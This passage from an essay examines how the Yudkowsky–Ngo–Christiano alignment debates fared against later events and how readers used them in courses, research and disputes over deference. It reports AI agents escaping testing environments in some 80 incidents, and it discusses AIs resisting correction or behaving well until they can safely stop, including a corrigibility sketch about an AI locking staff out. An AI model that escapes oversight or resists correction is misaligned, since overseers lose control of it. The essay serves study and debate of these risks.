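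Governments have behaved less uniformly than either Yudkowsky or Ngo suggested. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported in June that a US export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 out of public use. This forceful step against a leading company's product supports Ngo's view that governments will sometimes sacrifice a lot to avoid a risk. But it didn't stop Anthropic for long, since the company had released Fable 5.1 by October. After OpenAI's agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents, California sued the company over them in November, asking a court to order safeguards.

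Ngo had hoped that alarming demonstrations would persuade leaders to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also recorded a 77% increase in contributions to safety and alignment work between January and September. It attributed the increase to new staff, researchers moving into the area and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. This gives some support to the optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, who expected researchers to respond once problems became visible, but it doesn't show that the response will be sufficient.

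### Could anything have counted against them?

Some critics think the pessimists have protected themselves from evidence. In one LessWrong discussion, a critic complained that alignment researchers rarely bet and that many of their best-known ideas make no testable predictions until takeoff has begun. Another participant illustrated the complaint with a household robot. In 2019 Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had written about how hard it was to specify a task like cleaning a room so that a robot wouldn't break a vase nobody had mentioned. The participant imagined that by 2029 someone had built a robot that cleans well, breaks nothing, respects ordinary moral rules and lets people switch it off. The participant thought this should count as solving a substantial part of the problem, but expected many people on LessWrong to reply that they had never considered that part difficult.

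Some evidence suggests that they hadn't. One reply quoted an older comment that methods for preventing broken vases might fail badly for very intelligent systems. It also cited a 2019 list of about 30 sources of AI risk, in which specifying goals was only part of one entry. The participant who had proposed the robot example answered that preferring solutions that work for superintelligence is different from predicting that the household version will be easy. Shah added that papers for a general machine-learning audience were a poor guide to what their authors really worried about, because reviewers might reject a paper that mentioned AGI.

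Christiano responded by reviewing his own writing from 2014 to 2020. He had repeatedly predicted that AIs would understand what people approve of long before they became catastrophically risky. His main fears were that AIs would propose actions too complicated for people to judge, or would behave well until they could safely stop. He admitted one large mistake in expecting reinforcement learning over long tasks to use most of the computing power in training. A reader later asked whether this was really a large mistake, given that developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through problems at length. Shah's list of errors included two beliefs he held when he joined the field in 2017, that the problem was to write down the right goal for an AI and that ordinary deep learning would not lead to AGI.

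These reviews show that at least some alignment researchers held views that events could contradict. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, because a claim about a later stage of AI doesn't have to predict anything about an earlier one. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse under a train may still expect it to carry pedestrians safely, so a thousand safe crossings on foot won't prove the engineer wrong. If alignment failures become lethal only when an AI can defeat its overseers, the obedience of today's models may not count against his view either.

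Christiano thought this defence was incomplete, because Yudkowsky's writing had also given an impression of what would happen first. AI became a useful research assistant much earlier than a reader of that writing would have expected. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky, by all appearances, "didn't even expect AI systems to be able to talk" before they became potentially catastrophic. This mistake is a reason to put less trust in Yudkowsky's sense of how the later stages will unfold, though it doesn't refute his account of powerful AI.

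Pessimists who use the defence that the behaviour of weak AIs reveals nothing about strong ones also can't count the agents that escaped in 2026 as evidence for pessimism. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that alignment is very hard. They think agents have a 60% chance of escaping from tests in a given year if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. An escape should raise their estimate to about 89%, and a year without one should lower it to about 70%. If they think escapes are equally likely whether or not alignment is very hard, their estimate should stay at 80% whether or not an agent escapes.

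## How did readers use the records?

Most people who read the 2008 debate or the 2021 logs never joined the argument. Some left evidence of how they used the material in course outlines, follow-up research, reviews, and disputes about whom to trust. A reader who changed research topic after finishing a log but never said so would have left no evidence, so the documented uses probably make up a small share of the total and overrepresent readers who discussed what they read.

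### In courses

The best-documented use in a course is indirect. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, has an advanced course with a unit called *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*. In March 2026 the unit's optional resources still included "Yudkowsky contra Ngo on agents", Scott Alexander's essay about the first Ngo debate, not the log itself. Students who read only the essay will get its overstated version of Ngo's claim.

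Ngo compiled a widely used introductory course, the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, to give people from many backgrounds a high-level understanding of the problem and the main research directions. A chat log in which two specialists correct each other is badly suited to that purpose.

Newer courses have even less time for long readings. Students on MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) do no work outside their weekly meetings, so a log that takes hours to read would hardly fit. The weekly topics don't include the 2008 debate or the 2021 logs, and neither do those of the autumn 2025 fellowship run by TAISI, a Toronto group whose reading list is nearly a copy of BlueDot's. A log could still be among the readings for a particular week, so it is uncertain whether any course has required students to read either record in full.

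The questions raised in the debates have stayed in use more than the transcripts have. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, begins its strategy curriculum with the question of how AGI will arise. Students at MIT study questions related to takeoff by looking at trends in computing power and in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Nobody could have measured most of these trends in 2008.

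### Long logs and audio versions

Many readers struggled with the logs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found the forecasting discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky long and difficult, and recommended a shorter exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky in LessWrong's comments. Another reader, in notes on the first Ngo log, concluded that Yudkowsky was basically right but was "doing a poor job of arguing for the position", and that Ngo was patient and understanding.

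Some readers got help from others. One asked for a rephrasing of the argument that asking an AI for plans is dangerous even if people carry them out. Like Shah, this reader couldn't see why, in situations that people no longer understand, an AI would still be competent but no longer behave well.

Another commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, but very few encourage exactly what people want. The first reader then considered people who gain great power and turn against their society's values, could find no natural counterexample, and moved towards the commenter's view. This is one of the few documented cases of a reader changing their mind, and the commenter who persuaded them was not one of the debaters.

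Audio versions helped people who would rather listen. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into machine-read audio, released the Ngo and Christiano conversations. The same synthetic voice read every speaker's lines, so in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* a listener asked for a different voice for each person. Readers offered about $230 for such a version. Someone from Nonlinear estimated it would take one to four hours, but had no time to manage the work and worried about damaging the quality. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had also recorded a shorter option, the newsletter in which Shah (2022) summarised the debate. Another podcast release followed in 2025.

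### Research written in reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, wrote *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* soon after the first Ngo log and partly in response to it. In that log, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that plans powerfully would resist correction, and Ngo had asked why an AI couldn't also have goals about its own conduct. Byrnes tried to describe an AI with such goals.

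In the formula given earlier for Yudkowsky's search, the score U(*o*) depends only on the outcome. Byrnes's AI would also judge the whole course of action. It would ask how well a plan matches the idea of achieving the task, and how well it matches the idea "the humans will remain in control". It would then combine the two scores, for example as a weighted average:

w · R(a) + (1 − w) · C(a)

Here *R* is the score for results, *C* is the score for human control and *w* is the weight on results.

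The word "remain" in Byrnes's condition means that people must stay in control throughout, which no description of the final outcome can capture. An AI that cared only about whether people ended up in control could disempower them now and hand power back a century later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan to lock the staff out scores 9 for results and 1 for control, while a plan to keep them informed scores 6 for results and 9 for control. With equal weights, the averages are 5 and 7.5, so the AI keeps the staff informed. It would prefer to lock them out only if results had more than about 73% of the weight. A plan to remove the AI's own concern for human control would also score low for control, which gives the AI a reason not to carry it out.

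Byrnes's sketch answers the claim that a planner can care only about outcomes. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other objection, that training may give the AI a goal that only resembles the intended one. A clever plan might score 9 for control because it looks like one that leaves people in charge. Byrnes knew that his sketch depended on unsolved problems. In the question session after the logs, he asked whether anyone had an argument that the approach was fundamentally doomed, and not just reliant on solving "lots of hard-but-not-necessarily-impossible open problems". Someone replied with another question, because the later logs had left them less sure what "corrigibility" meant.

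One reader also told Byrnes that he was using the word "consequentialism" differently from Yudkowsky. Byrnes was unconvinced, but added a note to one of his articles saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. He accepted much of the pessimists' case. In a discussion of AI debate, he agreed that the most straightforward version would probably produce an AI with destructive goals, such as winning at any cost. But he doubted that this made disaster nearly certain, since developers could add training aimed directly at the AI's motives.

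Other readers used the comments to test individual premises. Ngo had told Yudkowsky that genes carry so little knowledge that each human generation has to relearn nearly everything, and Yudkowsky had broadly agreed. A commenter objected that most of the genome is junk, so there should be plenty of room for more knowledge if it were useful. Another replied that junk needs little maintenance, while useful genes need constant selection to remove harmful mutations.

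Ngo then restated his claim more carefully, saying he thought it was hard to get knowledge from the parents' brains into the genome and from the genome into the child's brain, and that large genomes might also be a disadvantage. He said he would be wrong if the main reason children don't inherit more knowledge was that it wouldn't be very useful. He admitted that this might explain why human babies can't walk, since evolution gave newborn deer that ability. Ngo said what would refute his premise only after an outsider prompted him, because both debaters shared the premise and had no reason to examine it.

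In November 2021 Bensinger copied extracts from these public comments into the channel where Shah and Yudkowsky were still debating. Alexander, who had commented, joined Yudkowsky for a follow-up chat. They started from how humans develop morally and discussed how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and when AIs behave like consequentialists.

### Whom to trust

Newcomers can't check every argument, so they also want to know whose judgement to rely on. In 2022, two posts used the debates to argue that people were relying too much on Yudkowsky's judgement.

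The first, Jotto's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), appeared on LessWrong in May. Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto wanted forecasters to publish their predictions in advance, word them so that everyone would agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky's claim to have come off better than Hanson in 2008 met none of these conditions. Jotto did praise him for betting with Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan.

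Jotto was particularly annoyed that Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus without posting forecasts of his own. In April those forecasters had brought their date for a weak form of AGI forward by about five years, and Yudkowsky had asked what their forecast would look like in three more years. In May they brought it forward again by a similar amount. Yudkowsky replied that his question had implied this second change, and claimed it as a successful prediction. A commenter answered that this was a weak test, because most people on the site would also have expected one such shift within three years. The commenter put the chance at 80%.

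Another reader thought the post exaggerated, because none of its quotations showed Yudkowsky claiming to have a great forecasting record. Jotto accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied".

Readers then started scoring the 2008 debate again in the comments. One guessed that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2, which seemed to support Yudkowsky's picture of a small team. Another replied that GPT-2 was very far from taking over the world, and that the leading projects now cost billions of dollars. One participant said this sort of discussion mostly reinforced Jotto's point that people should make specific predictions.

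The second post attracted a larger dispute. In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He was responding to a recent essay in which Yudkowsky had presented human extinction as virtually certain. That essay contained few new arguments but alarmed many readers, which Garfinkel took as evidence that they were relying on Yudkowsky's reputation.

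Garfinkel listed some of Yudkowsky's past forecasts, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction by default. In 2001 he guessed that his own team would build a smarter-than-human AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also discussed the 2008 debate, where he thought Yudkowsky had given weak reasons for an extreme forecast.

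One of those reasons was that a person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel was willing to suppose that about ten million lines of code would be enough to train an AI that matched a person. But he pointed out that developers might still need huge amounts of computing power, so a short program doesn't mean that a small team can succeed with cheap hardware.

Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had found it at least plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. The passage he quoted in a footnote is milder. Hanson had suggested the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" unless it referred to the last stage, after an AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected the AI to need some years to reach a critical point first. Garfinkel is right that the forecast would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, but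 a reader who skipped the footnote would misunderstand what Yudkowsky had said.

A critic in the comments compared the 1999 example to digging up someone's school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky's website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds spend years of their working lives trying to prevent an extinction they have predicted. The critic also thought events had favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson and cited Christiano in support, but later corrected this because Christiano thought Hanson had done better at predicting how sudden and concentrated progress would be.

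Garfinkel also complained that he couldn't find Yudkowsky publicly drawing lessons from his early mistakes. The critic cited Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue about Cotra's forecast, which discusses "a certain teenaged futurist" who had made bad predictions in 1999. The critic considered this admission of error plain, but it is oblique, and most newcomers would miss it.

### Two former opponents argue about deference

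Ngo made the most substantial objection to Garfinkel's post, although he had spent much of 2021 disagreeing with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but also one of the few best thinkers on a very difficult topic. He argued that people who never make bold claims have no embarrassing predictions, so a mixed record is "the price of entry". He wanted readers to correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's worldview significant weight.

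Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving reliable probabilities. Shah agreed that the probabilities matter, at least to people who have to make decisions now. He gave the example of a funder deciding how much to value work against pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, this work matters in only one of 10,000 possible futures, but if the risk from AI is below 50%, the work matters in more than half of them. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand.

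Ngo answered with a calculation about an imaginary organisation to help Yudkowsky with his health. He assumed that its value depended on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, which Yudkowsky might think 90% likely and Ngo 10%. If people halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and give him 30% of the weight, the result is

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

This figure is only twice Ngo's own, so he thought the exact degree of deference made little difference. Shah called the method "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses", because it could hardly make any project look ten times better than another.

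Ngo clarified that he wanted people to work out what each worldview recommends and divide their resources among the recommendations, rather than average probabilities. Shah considered this reasonable, but noted that the weights would still matter. Someone who lowered a worldview's weight from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of their money or time elsewhere.

They then disagreed about how to choose the weights. Ngo valued a coherent worldview, and Shah answered that most people who count as experts already have one. Shah would have preferred to know how well each expert's past advice had worked out, but he thought this was very hard to judge, so he was willing to also look at how accurate their beliefs were. I find Shah more persuasive for a funder choosing between grants, and Ngo for a researcher choosing which arguments to study.

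Garfinkel later posted reflections on the discussion, conceding that his post hadn't done enough to support its main claim about deference and that he should have explained that his examples were the first ones that came to mind. He would also have softened or dropped an example about the mathematics of rational choice, after Shah and another commenter pointed out a more favourable reading. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

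Jotto connected the two posts by sharing Garfinkel's. A critic found this inconsistent, because most of Garfinkel's examples were the kind of informal claims Jotto had refused to count. Jotto agreed that the examples weren't a proper forecasting record, but maintained that people should be free to question pundits whom nobody can formally score. The critic's complaint still seems fair to me, since if the 2008 debate is too vague to count in Yudkowsky's favour, it shouldn't count heavily against him either.

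A later commenter on Jotto's post thought it made an important point but focused far too much on Yudkowsky, because few people in the field have a significant forecasting record. Yudkowsky's defenders added that he doesn't ask for deference. In *AGI Ruin* he wanted people who could have written the list themselves without being prompted, not people who would read it and agree.

### Could the field act on the arguments?

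LessWrong's users review older posts each year, and one reviewer thought the first Ngo log might be the best of the MIRI conversations. The log contained many of the important arguments for why alignment is hard. But the reviewer suspected that the field couldn't take them in, because "a lot of people's jobs and funding rely on these arguments being false". Someone who accepts the arguments may not even want more alignment organisations or student groups, since nobody knows what they should work on. People who reach that conclusion have little reason to form a coalition, so they have less influence than the optimists.

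The reviewer regretted helping to build that field. Over the previous two years, they had invested in people who planned as if the arguments were wrong and hoped to improve the odds by staying on good terms with AI companies and giving them resources. The reviewer called this one of the biggest mistakes of their life and thought they would have avoided it by engaging more closely with the logs. Someone pointed out that the log hadn't existed two years earlier. The reviewer had seen a draft while helping to edit it, but agreed that many of the plans were already under way by then.

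This is a rare account of how a log affected someone's view of their own work, though the effect came late. It is much weaker evidence about the field. Salaries can make people reluctant to accept an argument even when it is wrong, and Shah and Christiano had given detailed reasons for rejecting parts of this one. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had been quite wrong and, like Ngo, cited GPT models as intelligent systems that weren't agents. Even so, this commenter feared that companies would give AI agents more and more control because agents would be more profitable than tools.

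The logs were mostly answers to people who asked why some proposal wouldn't work. The reviewer wanted the next conversations to be between Yudkowsky and Soares, or Yudkowsky and Wentworth, about what to do if none of the proposals worked.

*The problem of graceful deference* gives almost the opposite explanation for a similar complaint. It calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk from AGI, but argues that people followed him too readily and so put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. The author admits to once giving an elaborate justification for a research topic chosen mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and the author knew mathematics. Both accounts could be right if people adopted Yudkowsky's research problems but not his pessimism about solving them.
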